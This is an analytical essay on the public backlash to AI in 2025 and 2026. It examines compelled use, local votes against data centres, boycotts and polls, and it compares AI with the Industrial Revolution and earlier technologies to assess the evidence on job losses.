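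Surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, but surveys of firms find the reverse, as Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*. Microsoft's figures also put several European countries ahead of the United States. The gap between rich and poor countries is much better established, since the surveys of workers also find more use in richer countries. Cost clearly contributes to this gap. Microsoft reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot is free, has been gaining users quickly across Africa.

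### How much of this use people choose

In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that using AI was a "baseline expectation". Performance reviews would cover it, and teams that wanted to hire would first have to show that AI couldn't do the work. An employee who then opened a chatbot every morning might have liked it or feared a bad review, and the usage log would look the same either way. Rutgers found that 31% of employed adults say their job requires AI, which suggests that many workers are in a similar position.

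Other people use AI because a company has switched it on. Six in ten American adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, but most of them were only trying to look something up. In late 2024 Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to household subscriptions for Word and Excel in Australia and raised the price. A year later the Australian consumer regulator sued, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million customers by not telling them of a cheaper plan without the assistant. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. Subscription counts from before the refunds may therefore include many Australians who had not chosen to pay for AI.

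Students feel pressure to use AI even when nobody orders them to. In early 2025 the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, found that 92% of British undergraduates used AI, up from 66% a year before. Most of those who explained why said that it saved time or improved their work. A student who refuses must compete with classmates who have more time and more polished essays. Students who say they use AI to save time can be honest and still be partly trying to keep up, as seemed true of the parents who would pay more for an AI subscription when other children had one.

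Many people do choose to use AI, however. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), which drew on OpenAI's own records, found that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by July 2025. Messages unrelated to paid work, which employers have no reason to require, had grown from 53% of the total to more than 70%. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users paid for it. That is about 40 million people, who could have used a simpler version for free.

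In the Melbourne Business School survey, almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, such as pasting company information into a public chatbot, and more than half had hidden their AI use. These employees were not following orders, though some may have had a deadline they couldn't meet otherwise.

Compulsion therefore seems to explain much of the use of AI at work but little of its use at home. The limited use at work fits this, because workers who only want to satisfy a manager have no reason to use AI for more than a task or two. However, the tools may also be useful for only a few tasks in most jobs. Watching what workers do after an employer drops its requirement to use AI would be a better test, but few employers seem to have dropped one.

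### Opposition to data centres

Opponents of AI have had little success in slowing its use, but they have slowed the construction of data centres. According to Axios, developers cancelled a record number of American data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. Morgan Stanley analysts called public pushback "a binding constraint", meaning that it, rather than money or demand, was starting to limit construction.

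In the spring, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. By October a majority opposed building any more data centres, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Many people hold these views with little information. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found that opinion had become more negative since January, but that many people were unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them. This lack of knowledge could make people wary of anything new, which would be a sign of inertia. It could also mean that they had heard only about their neighbours' electricity bills.

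New York became the first state to stop construction of large data centres. Its legislature had passed a bill for a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul instead signed an executive order on 14 July 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). The one-year pause covers data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, and the state is to use the time to write rules for them. Hochul said that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill", and also mentioned water and noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Pausing construction while officials write the missing rules is close to the remedy that Ogburn's theory of cultural lag suggests.

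Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide moratoriums on data centres softened when AI companies promised to pay the related electricity costs and limit damage to the local environment. Some people would presumably oppose a data centre on any terms, but others were evidently objecting to the electricity costs and environmental damage rather than to data centres being new.

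### The elections of November 2026

In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, approved four rezonings covering about 546 acres of rural land for data centres. Opponents collected enough signatures to put all four to a vote. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but on 3 November voters still overturned all four rezonings, by about 80% to 20%.

Similar votes took place in ten states that day. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election site Ballotpedia, Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 local measures, 40 of which went against data centres. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) used a wider definition and found that 46 of 47 measures went against them, with about 73% of some 260,000 votes for restrictions. The only exception in both counts was the small town of Harwood, North Dakota.

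Lundry also sorted the measures by type, which is more revealing than the total.

| What voters decided | Number of measures | Average share for the restricting side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| A particular project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size | 14 | 71% |
| General rules for large developments or zoning | 5 | 51% |

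The last row fits poorly with inertia as an explanation. Rules such as a public vote on every big development would slow all kinds of change, so people who dislike change should have welcomed them. The rules passed narrowly except in Harwood, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected one requiring an independent review and a hearing for large industrial projects. The same day, 87% of voters in Perry, Ohio, supported a measure requiring developers of the largest data centres to post a financial guarantee before they could get a tax break. People may have found the general rules dull or hard to follow, but voters were much keener to stop a data centre, or to make its owner pay, than to slow down building in general.

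Lundry thinks the votes were mostly about the cost of living. People can't vote against the price of groceries, but they can vote against a building they expect to raise their power bill. In a poll by the firm TrueDot, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres and 15% named harms from AI. Some of the anger was about who makes the decisions. In the same poll, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, and 23% mentioned data centres themselves. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

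Candidates who campaigned against data centres also did well. Democrats who took hard-line positions on them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Gina Hinojosa, who won in Texas, had called for a moratorium until the state passed laws on water, electricity and property rights. In September her opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, had told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits, so by polling day both candidates supported restrictions. In Georgia, where electricity bills had become a grievance, Democrats won control, for the first time since 1996, of the commission that regulates electricity prices (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

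Data centres do not explain all of these results. Democrats gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, and with gains that large, nearly any Democratic position looks like a winning one. Exit polls differ on how much the subject mattered. In the NBC News poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In the Associated Press poll, about a quarter called AI data centres crucial. In the TrueDot poll, which OpenAI paid for, only 3% called them the most important issue.

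TrueDot also tested the wording of its own question, and the result is a reason for caution about the larger figures. It split its sample at random. Half were asked how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". The other half were first asked whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only those who said yes were asked how much. Of everyone in that half, 33% said that data centres had influenced their vote. Because the split was random, the 24-point difference came from the question. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the lower number, but who paid doesn't affect the comparison between the halves.

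Party loyalty also limited the effect. Lundry quotes the CBS exit poll, in which 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that Republicans voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A Republican in Ohio could vote against the data centre and for Jon Husted on the same ballot, although Husted's Senate opponent had been calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio".

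### Schools, strikes and boycotts

The two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (Education Week, 2026) reports that New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools and that Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Officials made these decisions, so the bans are poor evidence of what students want. A ban might still suit a student who uses a chatbot mainly because everybody else does, as long as classmates don't use one at home.

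Strikes over AI have mostly been about the terms of its use. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the agreement that ended the strike, a studio can't require a writer to use AI, but a writer may use it if the studio agrees. Video-game performers struck from July 2024 until June 2025 and won rules on consent and pay when a company makes a digital copy of a performer's voice or movements. Neither agreement tried to get rid of the technology. The framework knitters who protested in 1811 also objected mainly to how employers used machines.

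Consumer boycotts have been more visible than effective. In the spring of 2025, Luis von Ahn, the head of the language-learning app Duolingo, announced that the company would be "AI-first" and would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Many users promised on social media to delete the app. That summer Duolingo reported 47.7 million daily users, 40% more than a year earlier. Von Ahn told investors that growth was at the low end of the company's forecast because of the backlash, so Duolingo probably lost some users to the protest, but far fewer than it gained.

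A second boycott, QuitGPT, moved people from one chatbot to another. The campaign urged people to cancel ChatGPT and grew quickly in late February 2026, when OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon just after its rival Anthropic had fallen out with the department. Within days Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Those who switched were angry with OpenAI but did not object to using AI.

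Some young people have gone further and given up devices altogether. NPR's *Get with the times* describes a growing number of Luddite clubs on college campuses, whose members shun smartphones, and a series of events in New York without social media, called "The Summer of Ludd". Like the graduates who booed speeches about AI, club members are easy for journalists to find, but nobody seems to have counted them. Violence has been rare, but in April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

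### Whether resistance runs through politics

Events of the last two years largely support Mokyr's view that people resist a technology through politics and protest rather than by declining to buy it. AI use rose throughout, the boycotts barely affected it, and the resistance that brought change came from councils, governors and voters.

Opponents also tried one body after another, as Mokyr's formula suggests, looking for one that would side with them. In Wilmington they won a popular vote after losing in the council. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium, and opponents there and elsewhere turned to local ballots, according to the government-relations firm MultiState. Lundry counted seven measures on Maine ballots in November to pause construction, and all passed. Handloom weavers did not have this option because few of them could vote.

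The industry used politics too, with less success. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions on the elections through a network of organisations. Ruddock, who works for tighter control of such projects and so is not a neutral source, says the group achieved little with the money. Chow (2026) reports much the same in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

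Mokyr's contrast also fits less neatly because the votes were about buildings, not the chatbots Americans bought. None of the 47 measures would have restricted anyone's use of AI. If they had, the office manager at the plumbing firm might have voted the other way. So the results don't show that people would vote to ban a product they use, as the students in the TikTok experiment might have done.

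Opposition to data centres could still affect people's use of AI. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of the capacity planned in the United States. If that much capacity were delayed, companies might have to raise prices or ration their chatbots. This would also affect people who had opposed the data centres, though some would think it a fair exchange.

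### Who stays silent

A few hundred people can drown out a speaker in a hall of several thousand while those who liked the speech or were indifferent stay silent, so a report that the crowd booed does not show that most of the audience objected. Council meetings can mislead in the same way, because people with a grievance have much more reason to attend than people who are content.

Ballots are better evidence because everyone can vote and the votes are counted. But towns don't hold these votes at random. In most cases opponents first had to organise and collect signatures, which they would be unlikely to do where few people agreed with them. If residents opposed data centres in half of all towns and only those towns voted, opponents would win every time, and the whole country might seem to be against data centres. The real selection is less strict, since Lundry's list includes advisory votes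 in favour of data centres, but 46 out of 47 must still overstate the opposition.

A Stockton University poll suggests that voters in New Jersey are more opposed to data centres the closer they are to home. Voters were evenly split, at 40% each, on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in their own state and 65% in their own town.

Usage figures include people who would rather not use AI but do so anyway, and don't distinguish them from willing users. A clerk who opens an AI assistant because her manager checks counts as one weekly user, and so does a man who enjoys using AI to make pictures of his dog.

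## Comparison with earlier technologies: is this the usual reaction to the new?

People who expect the anger about AI to pass usually point out that crowds have objected to new machines before, that the machines spread anyway, and that later generations wondered why anyone had objected. Transformer, a publication about AI, argues this in *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*. One of its examples is Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe near Venice who complained to the city's ruler about the printing press in the early 1470s. He objected that cheap books taught young girls sinfulness from Ovid, and he was also losing work, since monasteries like his earned money by copying books by hand. The ruler ignored him. People later had similar worries about newspapers, radio, television and smartphones, all of which spread.

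Transformer argues that opponents of earlier technologies lost because there were so few of them. Hardly anyone earned a living by copying manuscripts or cropping cloth, while everybody else stood to get cheaper books and shirts. It estimates that active Luddites numbered in the low thousands, when up to a million people worked in textiles. It expects the same pattern with AI, with law students resenting software that does the work of junior lawyers but most people welcoming lower legal fees.

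In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that the present hostility is "special", because Americans have usually welcomed new information technology. He gives five reasons for the change. AI executives themselves predicted mass unemployment. Employers and search engines push AI on people who didn't ask for it. Data centres make its downsides visible. Technology companies had lost the public's trust before chatbots appeared, and many people expect AI to make a few very rich men richer.

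Krugman and Transformer could both be right, because hostility can be unusually strong and still fail to stop a technology. In her graduation speech, Gloria Caulfield also assumed that hostility fades as people get used to a new technology.

### Whether life changes too fast

The 63% of Americans who told Pew Research Center in February that AI was advancing too quickly might say the same of almost any change. An older survey question helps to check this. Since 1979, interviewers have asked Americans whether they agree that "science makes our way of life change too fast". The table gives selected years from the National Science Board's *Public assessment of whether science makes life change too fast* (2018) and the National Science Foundation's *2018 Digest* (2018).

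| Year | Agreed | Who ran the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 53% | National Science Foundation |
| 1985 | 44% | National Science Foundation |
| 1997 | 36% | National Science Foundation |
| 2001 | 39% | National Science Foundation |
| 2004 | 33% | University of Michigan |
| 2006 | 44% | General Social Survey |
| 2010 | 51% | General Social Survey |
| 2012 | 42% | General Social Survey |
| 2016 | 51% | General Social Survey |

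The low of 33% comes from the only year in which the University of Michigan asked the question. The figure jumped to 44% when the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, took over, so some of the rise may be due to the change of surveyor. Even within the General Social Survey, agreement fell nine points in 2012 and was back above 50% two years later, which is hard to connect with anything that happened in science. It is safer to say that between a third and a half of Americans have agreed for forty years than to read a trend into the whole series.

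The early figures are easier to compare, because one organisation collected them. Agreement fell by 14 points between 1979 and 2001, while computers arrived in most offices and many homes, and the internet followed. If rapid change in itself made people uneasy, agreement should have risen.

NORC's *Americans' Evolving Views on Science* (2025) reports that 29% of 1,122 adults agreed in September 2025 that science changes life too fast, down from 41% in 1998. But according to the documentation for the General Social Survey's *scichng*, the variable that seems to match, interviewers used this version, which began "One trouble with science is that", only in 1988, when 595 people (41%) agreed and 854 disagreed. NORC's baseline is therefore probably ten years older than stated, and its 29% doesn't belong in the table above. The true fall may also be smaller than 12 points, because nearly everyone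 answered online in 2025, and people agree with a statement more readily when an interviewer reads it to them. Still, Pew Research Center's *A third of Americans say developments in science are changing our way of life* (2023) gives a similar figure from a separate survey.

Roughly twice as many Americans say AI is moving too fast (63%) as say so about science in general (33%, according to Pew). If Pew's figure is right, general unease about speed can account for at most about half of the people who think AI is moving too fast, and only if everyone who thinks science is moving too fast thinks the same of AI. With the 2016 figure of 51%, the limit would be about four-fifths.

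AI may be changing life faster than science as a whole, so a general dislike of speed could explain AI's higher figure. But unease about speed used to go along with approval. In 2016, 51% of Americans thought science made life change too fast and 72% thought its benefits outweighed its harms, so at least 23% must have held both views. With AI, far more Americans are pessimistic than optimistic about its effect on society. *Do Americans Think Science is Moving Too Fast?* (2020), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, suggests that people combine unease and approval because they love technology that makes life easier but hate it when it makes their skills out of date and forces them to change.

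According to Demo Memo's *Science Makes Our Way of Life Change Too Fast* (2017), 68% of Americans over 70 agreed with that statement in 2016, compared with 48% to 53% of younger generations. General unease about change may therefore explain a good part of the worry about AI among people over 65, which their expectations about jobs didn't explain well. It accounts poorly for concern among the under-30s, which has risen to nearly the same level.

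### How people greeted computers and the internet

Computers are a good comparison because they threatened office jobs and pollsters asked about them while they were still new. The title of a 1972 article, *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns*, sums up an early national survey. *US weighs computers*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports a later Harris poll in which 60% of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life, while slightly more than half saw them as a threat to privacy.

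Some of today's fears about AI were once expressed about computers. In 1975 the magazine Creative Computing surveyed 843 people, who weren't a random sample and may have been keener on computers than most. Even so, its *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) records that more than a third thought computers dehumanised society to some extent, and that about a quarter thought computers took more jobs than they created. Young people felt more threatened than adults did. Some years later, *A survey of attitudes toward computers* reported that some Australians feared for their jobs and disliked the control computers might have over their lives, and warned that such attitudes could be a barrier to computers around the world. They didn't prove much of a barrier, and by 1999 most Americans were pleased with computers, so Caulfield could fairly cite this episode. But more people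 expect job losses now. More than 70% of American adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with the quarter in the magazine's survey who thought computers did.

By late 1998 the internet had reached 41% of American adults, up from 14% three years earlier. It was spreading about as fast as chatbots have, and its reach was nearly as wide as theirs in early 2026. Pew Research Center's *The Internet News Audience Goes Ordinary* (1999) found that 75% of users thought the internet a good thing and 14% a bad one, compared with 42% and 37% of non-users. That works out at about 56% good and 28% bad for the whole country. Pew asked only whether the internet was good because it brought together people with similar interests or bad because it brought together people with dangerous ideas, so the figures don't measure opinion of the internet as a whole. Still, they are clearly more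 positive than negative, the reverse of today's figures on AI.

People who stayed offline in 1998 felt little pressure to go online. Only 17% worried a great deal or a fair amount about what they were missing, and 57% didn't worry at all. Most users went online from home. This fits Krugman's argument that AI is different because people are compelled to use it, though schools and employers later came to expect internet access.

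His claim that Americans greeted emerging technologies with optimism needs narrowing. In the spring of 1999, Pew asked 1,546 people which of the century's changes had been for the better. Pew Research Center's *Technology Triumphs, Morality Falters* lists the answers:

| Change | For the better |
|---|---|
| Radio | 96% |
| The car | 91% |
| The computer | 87% |
| The internet | 69% |
| Mobile phones | 66% |
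| Nuclear energy | 48% |
| Fertility drugs | 43% |
| Cloning of sheep | 15% |

Cloning was about as new as the internet, and hardly anyone liked it. So Americans judged each technology separately rather than welcoming or rejecting everything new, which a general resistance to change can't easily explain. The answers about radio and cars are weak evidence of how people first reacted to them, because by 1999 nearly everyone had grown up with both.

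### A welcome that turned sour

Opinion of technology companies moved in the opposite direction from the one Caulfield described. Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact on the U.S.* (2019) reports that in 2015, 71% of Americans thought these companies had a positive effect on the country and 17% a negative one. By 2019, the figures were 50% and 33%. People had welcomed smartphones and social media, but they became less positive about the companies even as the technologies grew far more familiar.

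Technology companies weren't alone in this. Mercatus Center's *Amidst "Techlash," Many Americans Still View Technology Industry in a Positive Light* reports that opinions of churches, colleges and the media had fallen too. The positive rating of churches dropped seven points in two years, not much slower than the 21-point drop for technology companies in four. Opinions of science worsened later, during the pandemic. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans' views on the impact of science on society*, found that 73% of Americans thought science had a mostly positive effect in 2019, 57% in 2023 and 61% in October 2025. ChatGPT thus appeared when Americans had less faith in many kinds of institutions than a few years before, and some of the distrust of AI companies would probably have met any large new product from the same firms.

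This matters for weighing Krugman's five reasons, because concern about AI in Pew's surveys rose sharply only once, between December 2022 and August 2023. The big fights over data centres came later, as did the warning he quotes from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20%. Neither can have caused the jump. However, the heads of several leading labs had already signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Of the five reasons, distrust of technology companies fits the timing best. The others may explain why concern stayed high after 2023 and has kept growing among the young.

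Krugman says the companies made these predictions to impress investors and frighten businesses into buying. That may be partly true, but some executives probably also believed them, and the public would react much the same either way.

Other writers share his view that the hostility is unusual. William Quinn, a historian of financial bubbles at Queen's University Belfast, couldn't remember a boom with "such active hostility to it", according to The Star's *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (2026). He said people had both hopes and fears about electricity, bicycles and cars. The article adds that ordinary people could at least imagine taking part in earlier booms, for example by setting out for the California goldfields, whereas few can start an AI company. In a survey it cites, two-thirds of low-income Americans and nearly half of those with high incomes expected generative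 AI to leave people like them behind.

The writer Noah Smith likes AI and thinks much of the criticism is nonsense, but he agrees about the history. In an essay republished by Asia Times, he argues that caution about risk can't be the whole explanation, since Americans largely embraced the car, television and industrial automation, which were also risky, and people in South Korea and India are much less frightened of AI. He suspects that something has changed in the United States, such as its politics or its social divisions. Quinn and Smith both rely on general historical knowledge, because no polls measured public opinion of the bicycle.

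### The panics people remember

Transformer's list of failed panics has a selection problem that more examples wouldn't fix. Writers look for old complaints about things their readers know, and readers know the technologies that succeeded. Suppose 20 inventions met fierce opposition, 12 spread anyway, and opponents stopped or badly slowed the other eight. Someone who started from the inventions in use today would find 12 panics and 12 defeats, even though the opponents had succeeded in eight cases out of 20.

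Nuclear power is the clearest counterexample. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against switching on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. American utilities ordered almost no reactors for decades after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, though rising costs had already cut orders. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. In 1999, 48% of Americans called nuclear energy a change for the better, but this lukewarm support was evidently not enough to protect an industry that needed permission for every plant.

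Genetically modified crops have had mixed success. European governments stopped approving new ones between 1998 and 2004, and European farmers still grow very few, while American farmers plant them on most of their maize and soya land, although the science was the same in both places. The crops mainly saved farmers money, so European shoppers gained little from them and could avoid and oppose them without giving up anything useful.

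AI has something in common with each of these cases. A data centre, like a reactor, is a large building that needs permission, and local opponents have won most of the recent votes on them. A chatbot is more like a mobile phone, because its user benefits at once without needing anyone's permission. The history of reactors alone would suggest trouble for AI, while that of phones alone would suggest success.

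Whether resistance failed also depends on the standard used. Transformer says that there are very few examples of workers "being able to entirely block a new technology in the long run". That is probably correct, but opponents can gain a lot without achieving that. The shearmen of Trowbridge failed by this standard, but they kept out gig mills and shearing frames for perhaps a dozen years, a large part of a working life for a shearman of forty.

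### AI and the Industrial Revolution, point by point

Caulfield's own comparison was with the Industrial Revolution. It holds on some points and breaks down on others.

| | Britain, 1760s to 1840s | AI in the United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses | Hand spinners, handloom weavers, croppers, farm labourers | Probably beginners in office jobs and call-centre workers |
| Their political power | Fewer than one man in ten could vote | Every adult citizen can vote, with few exceptions |
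| How fast consumers gain | Cheaper cloth early, better real wages only after decades | Free chatbots at once, cheaper services mostly still to come |
| Pace of spread | Power looms went from 5% to 95% of cotton cloth in 30 years | About half of adults used chatbots after little more than three years |
| The state | Soldiers, hanging, repeal of old protections | National support, with restrictions in some states and towns |
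| Other work | Weaving for the spinners, very little for the weavers | Plenty for workers without degrees, less for graduates |

The two periods differ most in political power, as Transformer concedes. Lawyers, doctors and accountants are far more numerous than croppers were, and they have more influence over politics and the press. Handloom weavers could petition a Parliament they had no part in electing, whereas opponents of data centres in Ohio could overturn a council's decision at the ballot box.

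The consumers' gains are harder to judge. Transformer argues that the Luddites lost because the many people who benefited from machines drowned them out. But cheap cloth did little for families who spent most of their money on food, and real wages had risen only slightly by 1820. A farm labourer in 1812 had gained little beyond cheaper clothes. He may have been indifferent to the Luddites, and he had no vote. The mill owners had the backing of soldiers and an unelected upper house, which seems a simpler explanation for the Luddites' defeat.

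AI has reached consumers much faster. A chatbot costs nothing to try and can save its user an hour on the first day. If such gains were enough to quiet opposition, AI should be popular by now.

### What is happening to jobs

The evidence on whether people are right to fear for their work is still thin. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than it would have if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that firms are not laying these workers off: "They're not being hired in the first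 place."

The researchers warn that AI may not be the full explanation, and mention higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring spree. The hiring spree can explain why employment fell, since firms that took on too many people would shed some. But that alone should have returned employment to its old trend, and it is now well below it. Higher interest rates could explain part of the gap, and so could a trend that was slowing anyway, because a line drawn through 2005 to 2019 can't account for later changes.

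Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the start of job losses in finance, information and professional services to late 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November, when hardly any firm was using it, so something else must have started the decline. The power loom didn't start the fall in handloom weavers' wages either, but it kept them from recovering. AI could be doing the same to office hiring.

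Comparisons between industries are better evidence than the national total. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average in industries that use a lot of AI, but had hardly changed in the economy as a whole. According to a Korean report, *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다* (이, 2026), Goldman Sachs also found that across rich countries, jobs have grown more slowly since the second half of 2022 in the industries most exposed to AI, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States. Again the slowdown begins a little too early for AI to have caused it. The industries most exposed to AI, such as software, may also be those that interest rates hit hardest.

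Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, describes data showing that the job market for graduates in computer science and related subjects has been as tough as in a major recession. Workers without degrees are doing much better, and Guastella (2026), in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?*, reports that this may be their best job market in years. If that continues, AI will have reversed the usual pattern, in which machines replaced workers with little schooling and left the educated alone. According to Transformer, many graduates who are vocal about AI barely cared about self-checkout machines in supermarkets.

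Beginners who never get hired are an unusual group to lose out to a new technology. The framework knitters lived in the same villages, knew which hosiers were cutting rates and could walk to the workshop at night. A graduate with 200 unanswered applications doesn't know which of those jobs AI took, if any, and has no workmates to organise with. That may be one reason the anger has come out at graduation ceremonies and council meetings, where people are already together, rather than in strikes.

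Call-centre work comes closest to being a trade that AI is visibly shrinking. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026) uses company headcounts from around the world. It puts the number of call-centre workers 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without such a fall. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office jobs kept growing. This makes a general slump an unlikely cause, though it doesn't rule out other changes in the industry.

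The Philippines doesn't fit this picture. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding. That figure includes computing and other office services as well as call centres, which may partly explain the growth. AI could also be moving work there. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that firms can trade labour across borders more easily when software reduces language barriers. If she is right, a call-centre worker in Manila may be benefiting from the same tools that put one in Ohio out of work.

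Call-centre employment has so far been falling by roughly 2% a year, while the number of handloom weavers fell by an average of more than 5% a year between 1820 and 1850. The slower decline may not last, since the weavers' numbers also held up for years after power looms came into use and then fell very fast.

### Whether there is other work to go to

Most workers who leave call centres find other jobs. Revelio Labs found that in middle-income countries, half of those who move go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% reach the technical and customer-success jobs where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Goldman Sachs research, as summarised by the consultancy Whiteboard Advisors, found that workers who lost jobs to new technology earned less than others for a decade afterwards.

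*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, forecasts that the US economy could create more jobs in the next ten years than automation replaces. But it also estimates that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, with a range from 6 million to 16 million. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a certificate or other credential. More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, such as office support and retail, so professionals may be the most vocal of those who lose out, but not the most numerous. The forecast covers automation of all kinds, and its range is wide because much depends on how fast firms adopt it.

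Earning a credential takes time and money, so Polanyi's argument about pace applies here. Colleges that could retrain most displaced clerks as nurses over ten years would have room for only a fraction of them if all the clerks lost their jobs within two years.

### What the parallel can support

The Industrial Revolution is good evidence that machines can make a country rich while leaving many of its workers worse off for a generation. Telling the graduates not to worry because it all turned out well therefore doesn't address their concern. It is also fairly good evidence that finding other work calmed people more than getting used to the machines did. Spinners could move into weaving, while weavers had almost nothing to go to, and the riots over machinery died away as wages and hiring picked up.

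The comparison with the Luddites doesn't support a forecast that the backlash will fail, because the government that defeated them didn't need their votes. Opposition to chatbots may well fail, since half the country uses them. But opposition to data centers has already succeeded in dozens of places, and a company that can't build them will have less AI to sell.

The Industrial Revolution is a single case, so we can't predict from it whether enough new work will appear this time. After 1850 British employers hired clerks, designers and railwaymen to do things that no machine of the day could do. The same will happen again only if people can do some things better than AI and employers will pay for them. Transformer allows that the gap between losing the old work and finding the new may last longer than it did for the weavers, or never close.

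Pessimists can't rely too heavily on the parallel either. Those who compare today's office workers with the handloom weavers have chosen the trade that did worst. They could have chosen the printers, who accepted steam presses with little trouble, or the early weavers, who prospered for a generation on machine-made yarn. Nobody in 1790 could have predicted from the spinning machines alone what would happen to weaving.

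Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues that governments should aim for full employment and not rely on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. He would spend some of the gains from AI on creating jobs in care, education and public services, because workers with more than one offer can hold out for better pay and conditions. Though he does not argue from the British record, his conclusion fits it, since the handloom weavers of 1820 rarely had a second offer. It is unclear whether a government could create such jobs as fast as AI removes others, and it would have to start before it knew how many were needed.
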